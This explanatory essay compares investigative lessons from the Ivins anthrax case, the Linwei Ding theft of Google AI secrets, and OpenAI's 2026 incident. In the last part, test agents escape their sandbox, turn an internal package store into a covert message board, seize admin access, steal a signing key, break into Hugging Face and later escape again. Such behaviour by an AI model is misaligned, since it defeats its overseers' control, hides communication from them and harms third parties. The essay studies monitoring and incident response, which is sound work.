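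Scientists sequenced the DNA of the odd colonies, compared it with that of the original Ames strain, and chose four mutations that they could detect reliably. Outside laboratories developed a test for each. Meanwhile the FBI used subpoenas and searches to collect 1,070 samples of Ames cultures. By early 2007 the tests had found all four mutations in eight of the samples. According to the National Academies' *Committee Evaluation of Statistical Analysis Report*, an appendix to the review, seven of the eight came from the Army institute. Investigators used the submission records to trace all eight to one batch of spores, RMR-1029, which Ivins kept in a flask in his laboratory's cold room.

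This match compared mixtures of bacteria, mostly ordinary Ames with a few rare variants, whereas a DNA match to a person compares one genome with another. Ivins had created RMR-1029 in October 1997 by pooling several shipments from Dugway with 22 batches that he and a technician had grown. Combining so many batches in one flask gave rare variants many chances to get in, which is probably why the mixture was so distinctive.

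The Department of Justice wrote that the tests had "conclusively identified" the flask as the source. The National Research Council found the results consistent with that conclusion but said they did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another stock. The investigators had not rigorously explored this possibility.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each of the four mutations turns up in one unrelated stock in 50. If they arise independently, all four would appear together in only one unrelated stock in 6.25 million, and a match would be close to conclusive. But if certain ways of growing anthrax tend to produce all four, another laboratory using the same methods could end up with the same mixture, and multiplying the four probabilities would not be valid.

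The tests also could not measure how common each mutation was in the mixture, only whether it was present, so nobody could compare the proportions in the letters with those in the flask. Two of the letters tested positive for all four mutations, and the National Research Council thought the FBI should have examined material from all four recovered letters. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the genetic tests generally valid but criticised the FBI for learning too little about how the mutations arise and for not quantifying the match's uncertainty.

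### From the flask to a person

The FBI and the Justice Department replied to the National Research Council in February 2011 that the case had never rested on science alone and that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins. This is a reasonable answer to a review that considered only the science. But the rest of the case was not independent of the flask, because investigators had used the flask to decide whom to examine most closely.

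How they counted the people with access to it also mattered. In September and October 2001, 14 people could enter the laboratory suite where Ivins kept the flask. Since the flask's creation, up to 377 people had been able to enter that suite or one in a second building, where staff sometimes left small samples overnight before experiments. Another 42 had entered a Midwest laboratory to which Ivins had sent some of the material.

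The investigators looked into all of these people but concentrated on the 14. They reasoned that the culprit had been working with the spores that autumn, because the letters referred to 11 September and the second batch was purer than the first. They may have been right, but the National Research Council pointed out that the spores in the letters had not come straight from the flask. If the spores derived from it at all, someone had used a little of its contents to grow more. A thief could have taken that small amount at any time since 1997 and grown the spores elsewhere.

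To trace what had left the flask, investigators had to start from a log that Ivins kept himself. It contained an arithmetic error of 100 millilitres and omitted 14 withdrawals. They checked it against laboratory notebooks and interviewed the recipients, but about 220 millilitres remained unaccounted for. The door records were more independent of him but went back only to August 1998.

Those door records were some of the strongest evidence against Ivins. In the first seven months of 2001, he spent less than nine hours in the laboratory suite outside normal working hours. In September alone he spent more than 31, much of it late at night in the days before the first mailing. He was there late at night again before the second mailing, and then these visits tapered off. He said he had gone there to get away from a difficult home life, but in his emails from those weeks he described things at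 home as improving, and he recorded no experiment in his notebooks that needed so much time.

This deserves real weight, but door records cannot show what Ivins did in the suite. The Department of Justice cited experts who thought his hours there were consistent with preparing the letters. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating how long the preparation took, which might have been anywhere from two or three days to several months. Investigators cleared the other 13 people partly because none had spent long periods alone in the suite, and that reasoning works only if the culprit made the spores there.

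Other evidence concerned Ivins's behaviour. The sender had posted the letters in Princeton, New Jersey, near the premises of a sorority that Ivins had been obsessed with for decades. Ivins had a habit of driving long distances to post parcels under false names, and he had no alibi for most of either mailing period. Yet no physical trace connected him to the letters. The fibres on the envelopes matched nothing from any of the searches, and the only human DNA came from an FBI laboratory technician. Investigators suspected that he had used the photocopier in the institute's library. They collected sample pages from copiers in or near every laboratory known to have the strain, but none matched the marks on the letters to the senators.

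The FBI may have taken some ordinary mistakes for signs of guilt. For example, Ivins had told colleagues that the Ames strain was in laboratories all over the country, which would have made the spores nearly impossible to trace. But a leading expert on anthrax genetics had believed this too, and was surprised to learn in 2008 that only about 15 laboratories had the strain.

Ivins also passed a polygraph test in 2002. Investigators later learned that he had been taking psychiatric medication and sent the results to two more examiners, who found "classic" signs that he had tried to defeat the test. The Department of Justice explains that not all examiners knew how to spot such signs in 2002. But the two examiners did not review the results blind, because they were also given the new information about Ivins. As with Kelley, the test ended up counting against the suspect when it should have counted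 slightly in his favour.

### Ivins's two samples

In February 2002 a subpoena required the Army institute to provide a sample of every Ames culture it held. The scientists who looked after the cultures prepared the samples themselves. The instructions were to take bacteria from many colonies and smear them onto a slant, a tube of growth jelly. A sample taken from a single colony would almost certainly lack the rare variants the FBI needed to find.

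Ivins and his senior technician submitted their first samples on 27 February. The samples were rejected for the FBI's collection because they were in homemade tubes instead of the commercial ones the instructions specified, and the Army laboratory that had received them destroyed its copies. Ivins submitted new samples on 10 April. The one supposed to come from RMR-1029 contained none of the four mutations.

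However, the instructions required duplicates, and the Army laboratory had sent one set to Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University. In late 2006 the FBI discovered that Keim still had the February set. The sample in it that Ivins had labelled RMR-1029 contained all four mutations.

On 29 March, between the two submissions, Ivins attended a meeting about the investigation. His supervisor described the odd colonies in the letters and told the scientists not to pick single colonies when preparing samples. The Department of Justice argues that Ivins submitted a true sample in February because he still believed that his flask contained no variants, and a misleading one in April because he had learned otherwise.

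Ivins suggested that a technician had prepared the April sample, but both technicians denied it. He also said that he had not yet received the instructions and would have picked a single colony, as he usually did. The notes of the March meeting suggest that he had received them. The other evidence is weaker, because the agent who spoke to him by phone in February no longer remembers the call and only believes that he faxed them to Ivins.

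The FBI tested whether an honestly taken sample could have missed the mutations. Its scientists sampled the flask 30 times according to the instructions and found at least three of the four mutations every time. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent, although missing all four mutations would presumably be much rarer than missing two. More importantly, the experiment covered only samples taken according to the instructions, and Ivins claimed that he hadn't followed them.

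In March 2001 Ivins sent a university in the Southwest some spores that may have come from RMR-1029, and those also tested negative for the mutations. The Department of Justice suggests that they came from a different flask or that dilution had made the mutated spores too scarce to detect. If dilution could explain that negative result, investigators have to consider whether something equally innocent explains the result for the April sample.

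The National Research Council concluded that the genetic evidence for a substituted sample was weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed. It also found that the instructions were too imprecise to ensure that laboratories prepared their samples consistently. The FBI had asked a possible suspect to prepare the April sample without anyone watching. That sample could have been a deliberate deception, a careless breach of the subpoena or a misunderstanding.

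### How to consult a possible suspect

The FBI needed the Army institute, whose scientists knew how the strain had spread, what a normal colony looked like and which equipment could dry spores. Excluding them all would have slowed an urgent investigation and removed honest experts along with a possible culprit. But the FBI could have used the scientists' knowledge without letting any of them control evidence that might incriminate them.

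The FBI should have started by securing the flasks. Agents, with a scientist from another laboratory, could have sampled every flask themselves and then sealed it. The FBI did not put RMR-1029 out of Ivins's reach until April 2004, two and a half years after the attacks. If it had sampled the flask in the first weeks, there would have been no dispute over the April 2002 sample.

Each sample should then go to at least two laboratories that have no stake in the result and cannot destroy each other's copies. Keim's duplicates are the best argument for this. They also show why investigators should keep rejected material. The Army laboratory had a procedural reason to discard its copies, and nobody knew then that they would matter.

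Examiners should work blind. Investigators replace the names on the samples with code numbers and add some samples whose contents they already know, to help catch careless or dishonest examiners. If Ivins had received coded plates in January 2002, he could still have described which colonies looked alike, but he would not have known whether he was helping himself or accusing a colleague. A second expert examining the same plates separately would have given the FBI an answer to compare with his. Similar precautions make sense when investigators rely on an AI model that took part in the breach.

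Investigators also have to keep technical questions separate from news about the case. They can ask a possible suspect how to grow spores or preserve variants without revealing what they have found in the letters. At the March meeting, the scientists heard both technical questions and case news, including how the FBI hoped to trace the spores, while they were still preparing their own samples. The FBI had a good reason to explain the method, because it depended on the scientists to sample correctly. It would not have needed to tell them anything if its own agents had done the sampling.

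## Linwei Ding and the theft of AI secrets from Google

Google caught Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copying files in December 2023, but closed the case without finding out how much he had taken. Three weeks later it discovered that he had been copying confidential documents about its AI computing systems since May 2022. Google identified the culprit before it knew the extent of the theft, whereas the FBI knew about the anthrax letters at once and spent years looking for the sender.

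In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding was appealing in October 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

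### The uploads nobody noticed

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that makes thousands of AI chips run as one supercomputer, so he had legitimate access to this kind of material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last of the main series to 2 May 2023. He pasted material from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The department's original *Indictment* (2024) put the total at more than 500 files, and the later one put it at more than 1,000. The business magazine The Wire China, in a long account of the trial, put it at more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors presented 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

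Google's systems logged employees' uploads, but nobody noticed Ding's. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that the copying removed details, such as a document's author and folder, that the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive files. The uploads were also hard to spot because Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. That came to roughly two billion over the period of Ding's main uploads, so his files were about one event in two million. Once investigators searched Ding's history specifically, they found the uploads within a week.

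The logs recorded which device and account had moved the files, and many file names matched internal codenames for Google's AI chips. Ding's lawyers accepted that he had copied the files, so investigators didn't have to establish who did it, which is the hardest part of many insider cases. The main dispute was over his purpose, which the logs didn't show.

Prosecutors tried to establish that purpose by comparing the uploads with his search for work in China. Ding had kept notes since joining Google and had been talking to a Chinese recruiter since 2020, but he began uploading the notes only in May 2022, the month he spoke to the head of Rongshu, a Beijing technology company. Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer in June. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the prosecutor Molly Priedeman told jurors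 that when investors wanted more technical detail, Ding uploaded more documents. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show exactly what he planned to do with any particular file.

### The interview and the affidavit

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues.

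Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had wanted a record of his own work, had no other job and wasn't looking for one. Two weeks earlier, as chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan, he had asked investors on stage in Beijing to fund a copy of Google's computing platform.

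Ding then signed what Google called a self-deletion affidavit, and Fuller closed the case. In the affidavit, Ding stated that he had searched his devices and accounts for non-public Google information and permanently destroyed every copy.

Google's mistake was to investigate only the files that had set off the alarm. Missing one upload in two million was more excusable than failing to check Ding's earlier uploads once it had his name. Google could have checked them before the call without his knowing, and Fuller could then have asked Ding whether there were any others, already knowing the answer.

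Google also took a risk with the affidavit, because it was asking a suspect to destroy evidence that nobody had preserved. If Ding had kept his word, he would have erased the first account before Google knew to look there, and investigators might have had little more than a list of file names. Instead, the FBI found more than 1,000 files there five weeks later, and prosecutors could show that he had signed a false statement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds, citing the Justice Department, that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, which was after he signed. A company in this position should preserve the files first, with the employee's consent or through the police, and then ask for deletion.

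### Who scanned the badge

According to Google's door records, Ding entered his California office on 4, 6 and 8 December, but he was in China on those days. The interview was on 8 December. If Fuller had checked only the door records, he might have dropped his correct impression that Ding was somewhere else.

The two indictments describe a safeguard against this. If someone uses an employee's badge in one place while the employee's account connects from another, the system should generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch between the locations of Ding's badge and laptop. Ding also uploaded files from China, although the U.S. Department of Justice says Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling there.

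Investigators knew from Ding's travel that the badge entries were false, but not who had made them. In late December they checked footage from the entrance cameras and saw another employee scanning his badge. When they asked her why, she said Ding had wanted her to scan it from time to time while he was travelling, to make it look as though he was at work.

She had been Ding's intern. She testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a company, and that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023. By her account, she knew she was creating a false record but thought she was just doing him a favour over attendance. She had an obvious reason to play down what she knew, but the trial reports mention nothing that contradicts her, and Ding had no need to tell her more.

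She was still a collaborator, since her scans helped to hide where he was. If asked whether she had helped anyone steal trade secrets, she could have honestly answered no. Investigators are more likely to find people like her by asking about small favours, such as whether a colleague ever wanted them to cover an absence or lend a pass. They also need to allow for the habit she described of people swiping for one another. Door records were some of the strongest evidence against Bruce Ivins, but in a building with this habit, they can place an innocent person at the scene or hide a guilty person's absence.

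### The handover to the FBI

Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later, someone outside Google told its security team about the presentation in Beijing, and within about an hour the team suspended his network access. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop and emptied the trash folder. Google locked the laptop completely about half an hour after that.

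Google was right to act quickly, because Ding had spent that day trying to open internal documents. But suspending his account alerted him, and Google left him overnight with a laptop that contained evidence. It should have locked the account and the laptop at the same time. His deletions did little damage, because the laptop's activity log had recorded them and the copies in his personal account survived.

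The same log recorded Ding deleting voice-changing software. Prosecutors said that he had set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president, given the address as a reference to a Chinese startup programme, and downloaded the software the day before a scheduled reference call. This was good evidence that he had prepared for the call, but it remains unclear whether the call took place.

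Google could search its own logs, footage and devices without a warrant, and on 4 January its staff collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home. It had no right to search the house or his personal devices. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January. Agents discovered that he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, quickly obtained a warrant, and searched the house on 6 January. On 13 January they executed a second warrant, for the contents of his two personal accounts. These were Google accounts, but a company that searches a customer's private files to build a case against an employee invites a legal challenge, which prosecutors could avoid by getting a warrant.

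Google waited about a week after the tip before calling the FBI, and if it had waited two more days, Ding could have been in China. Google could have called on 29 December and kept working on the logs. Companies have to be careful once the police are involved, because a court may treat an employer as the government's agent if the police direct its work. American limits on searches and questioning, which normally bind only the government, could then apply to the employer. The company and the police should therefore record who asked for each search.

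Judge Chhabria ruled that the jury could not hear Ding's answers to the FBI, because agents had questioned him in custody without reading him his rights to silence and a lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025) describes how 18 officers broke down the door at about six on a Saturday morning, pointed guns at Ding and handcuffed him. Two agents then removed the handcuffs and questioned him in a car for most of the next three hours. They told him that he was "free" and not under arrest, but Chhabria ruled that no reasonable person would have felt able to leave. In one of the excluded answers, Ding said that he took confidential notes only for his career. Chhabria let prosecutors use the contents of Ding's devices, because knowing the passwords to his own phone and computers was not evidence of his guilt.

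Fuller's interview had no such problem, because he was a private investigator speaking to an employee on a video call. The jury heard him describe Ding's denials, which prosecutors used as evidence of deceit. But the call also alerted Ding, who booked his one-way ticket six days later. Ding was already preparing to move to China, so the interview may not have changed his plans. A suspect with no plans to leave might have used the following weeks to destroy the evidence.

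### What the defence disputed

Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury, "You are not here to decide whether Linwei was a bad employee." The defence said the notes were for his own use, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken the reasonable measures the law requires to protect them. More than 160,000 people could open many of the documents, and some carried no confidentiality notice. Some of the information was already in published patents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mentions a cartoon among the items marked "Confidential". A defence expert, Steve Novak, found it implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from what Ding took. Miller's *Google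 supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (2026) reports that Novak nevertheless thought some of the information would be valuable to competitors.

Much of this seems to have persuaded the jury. According to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), jurors found 97 of 112 alleged secrets unproven (trial reports gave a slightly lower total of 105 documents). The jury still convicted Ding on every count. Each count covered a whole category of secrets, so proving a few was apparently enough.

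The lack of evidence that Ding transferred the files was a weaker point, because the theft charge depended on what he intended when he took them, not on whether he later passed them on. His messages also cast doubt on the idea that the files were innocent notes. In August 2022 the head of Rongshu asked him to tell its staff about Google's internal document library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge wasn't, once someone had left the job. He kept uploading documents even though he evidently understood this distinction.

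The espionage charges failed because the evidence of Ding's intent dated from after the thefts. The charged thefts ended in April 2023, but prosecutors relied on a November 2023 presentation that cited Chinese state policy and an application from around December to a government talent programme in Shanghai. At a hearing reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Investigators can know the minute of every upload and still have only later conduct as evidence of what the person intended at the time. Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges early on, saying in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought them if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

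He had no such doubts about the theft, which he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" at sentencing, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. He sentenced Ding to more than the standard range of zero to six months, though the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, a $25,000 fine. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

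## The warnings OpenAI had before its agents broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and were looking for the answers. OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July, but its staff had come across similar conduct in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI repaired the system its agents had broken into without working out what the agents were doing, a mistake similar to Google's when it caught Linwei Ding and examined only the files that had set off its alarm.

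Most of the detail comes from two OpenAI documents dated 26 August 2026, a technical report and a shorter post titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. In both, OpenAI describes its own decisions without naming the people who made them.

### The first notes

Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access. They got standard software from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could fetch software from the internet, and many agents logged in to it with the same credential.

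On 20 April, an agent wrote a file to Artifactory that did not belong there, the first known case. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory connect to the internet for it, but failed and left a file behind.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that found the file to upload it, although it thought this probably wouldn't work. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began writing their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. The shared credential already let them write files without exploiting a software flaw, so a search for flaws would have missed the board.

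Also on 13 May, an agent looked for the missing file on Hugging Face, using a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed online. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this resembled a search for a way in, though they saw no evidence that the agents had found one. OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face privately about the activity he flagged. If the researchers are right, the agents began probing Hugging Face eight weeks before they broke in.

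By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. The team therefore had evidence that agents in separate runs were communicating and that the sandbox was not keeping them off the internet. OpenAI does not explain in either of its two accounts whom the team told or what it did next.

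Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but the leaders who would have to respond to an incident were still unaware of the message board in July. Similarly, the people who first received warnings about Robert Hanssen did not pass them on.

There may have been other warning signs. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* cites three unnamed people who said that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. These could be notes from the message board, but nobody has confirmed this. One of the three also described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't respond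 when asked to describe them.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in Artifactory to give themselves administrator access. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued.

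This decision is hard to defend because the responders had understood so much, though they seem to have missed the administrator access, which OpenAI reports finding only on 5 July. The agents had permission to attack the targets in their tasks, but not to attack OpenAI's package store or pool their work with agents in other runs. Responders could have seen that the agents had exceeded their permission by comparing what they had done with what the task allowed. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. The staff may have thought that an evaluation of hacking was bound to produce hacking, and that stopping it every time an agent probed something would make it useless.

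On 29 June agents ran their own commands inside Artifactory for the first time, through a plug-in they had installed. They kept using the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June, they would probably have prevented both.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board on 5 July, eight days after their own responders had found it. They also did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. The late-May team may have worked in a different part of the company, but the on-call staff were already part of incident response.

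### The repair and the restart

The outage set off another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and the plug-ins, and concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then brought a rebuilt version online, removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

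The responders handled the software flaw well. They kept the evidence, repaired the service in less than a day and told the company that could fix the flaw for everyone else. But they treated the flaw as the problem and paid too little attention to the agents' conduct. Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, so the clearest sign of that conduct disappeared from the live system before the leaders had heard of it.

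Investigators examining the agents' conduct would have asked which models were involved, when they had started communicating and whether OpenAI was still training them. The preserved storage probably held many of the agents' notes, and their chains of thought were explicit about what they were doing. If the investigators had known about the late-May team, they could also have asked its members what they had seen. Fixing the flaw did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, so the flaw can't have been the whole root cause.

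OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July without having dealt with the agents' conduct. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these evaluations. Resuming would have been reasonable if the flaw had been the only problem. There was some evidence that the repair had worked, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory had failed on 6 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

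OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the July break-in "primarily as a security issue". It realized only later that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

### What the earlier violations left behind

Later on 8 July, agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt Artifactory. They could no longer leave notes in files, so they put their messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the first board and the internet route existed.

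The agents had no memory of the first board from earlier runs, but training changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely in future. If an agent got a missing file through the message board and then completed its task, training would have reinforced its use of the board. Wiping the board would not have removed that tendency from the model's weights.

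OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model. As the run went on, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed their surroundings more often. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels and had "likely" made using Artifactory as a message board a more obvious idea.

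This is plausible but unproven. The agents that wrote the first notes in May had no earlier Artifactory board to learn from, so the July agents might have invented theirs too. OpenAI also believes the behaviour started with legitimate training in teamwork, where communicating with other agents is useful. One test would be to run the same evaluation many times with a version of the model saved before the first board appeared. If agents running that version set up boards just as often, the carry-over from the first board would matter less.

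If OpenAI is right, however, the late-May warning was the most valuable one it received. At that point it could have paused training and removed the examples in which agents gained from breaking the rules. By 5 July it would have had to retrain or withdraw the model, because repairing a server would no longer have been enough.

A second consequence appeared on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model made themselves administrators. Other agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' access passes six days earlier. They had left the key material, and code for forging passes, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The later agents found and used this material, so they did not have to repeat the theft.

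Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the theft of the key, which happened because OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July without understanding the agents. OpenAI had to deal with both the first model and the key, because withdrawing the model would have left the key for the second model to find, and replacing the key would not have changed the first model's habits.

### Whether OpenAI should have acted sooner

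In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", acknowledging that the failure to respond was a mistake. The post's wording is closer to the facts, because by 27 June staff did not need hindsight to know that agents were communicating through a system OpenAI had provided for something else.

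Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as missing some warnings and failing to act on others. OpenAI apparently missed the file of 20 April and the note of 12 May. In late May and on 27 June, employees saw what was happening, but the company didn't stop it. Better monitoring would help catch the kind of signs it missed, but would not by itself make anyone act on an alert.

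Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the probing of Hugging Face in May could have prevented the July break-in. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the probing a clear warning sign. They are probably right, provided OpenAI would have used the time to investigate the agents' conduct. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, because the agents escaped in July through a different flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI could have stopped the run, repaired Artifactory and restarted the evaluation a week earlier, with much the same result.

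### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

In August OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It gave more detail in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company replayed the incident with its new monitors running, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

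The replay is better evidence than a bare assertion, but it doesn't test whether monitors built without knowledge of the incident would have caught it. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour in this incident, and it says it had the benefit of hindsight. The examiners who reread Bruce Ivins's polygraph results had a similar advantage. A fair test would use incidents that the people building the monitors had never seen. It would also count false alarms, because staff may start to ignore alerts that are usually false. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

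According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were running commands inside a customer's system at Modal, a cloud computing company, about 44 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. If the new monitors would have raised the alarm only a little more than 30 hours before the break-in, they would have been in time for Hugging Face but too late for Modal's customer. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as believing that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services". That is hard to reconcile with the timeline unless the alert would have come much earlier than the 30-hour figure suggests.

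OpenAI has partly accounted for the risk that its monitors will recognise only familiar misconduct. The first layer of its system looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Diario TI reports that a second layer also checks a random 5 percent of the traffic that the first layer doesn't flag. This gives the company some chance of finding new kinds of misconduct, although a rare event could easily fall in the other 95 percent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves an intention to cheat out of its chain of thought.

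The claim also covers only the alert. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert correctly in most respects, but the run continued.

### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new escalation rules, its monitors are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August the company was working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

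On 27 June the on-call staff apparently thought they needed a reason to stop the run, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. A time limit also prevents staff from using a long investigation as an excuse for doing nothing. On 19 July, when OpenAI finally noticed the agents' activity, responders took about five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping the runs. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

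OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It is specifying which teams must join a response, who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it. Under these rules, the late-May team would have had to report what it saw, and on 7 July someone would have had clear responsibility for the restart.

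The wording of the 30-minute rule still leaves a gap. The alert of 27 June was not a false positive, since agents were sweeping the network. Staff let the run continue because they didn't think the activity required stopping it. If they can call an alert a false positive whenever they judge the activity harmless, they could make the same decision again. OpenAI should define a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen.

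The rules were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It got past the network restrictions through the system that looks up internet addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitors detected this in about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the alert was in the most severe category, the 30-minute rule would have required a pause within roughly 50 minutes of the escape.

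Part of the delay may have been technical. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, and Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* reports that engineers had to end the run by hand. The new monitoring worked quickly in a case nobody had rehearsed, which is better evidence that it works than the replay is. But OpenAI could not stop the run quickly once it knew about the escape.

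When OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route. The monitors had rated some of these cases as less severe than the company expected. Staff had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was seeking, they took this as a sign that its requests had not reached outside services, when in fact they had. A responder who makes this mistake can follow the 30-minute rule exactly and still let the run continue.

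*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concluded that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had not been enough. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It added two independent blocks on the route the agent had used, revised its procedures for stopping a run and decided not to resume training the model involved. By November it was using teams of its own strongest models to look for ways out of its sandboxes.

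## How Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed the breach

Hugging Face investigated the July break-in for a week without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't realise they recorded an attack on another company. The two inquiries came together on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

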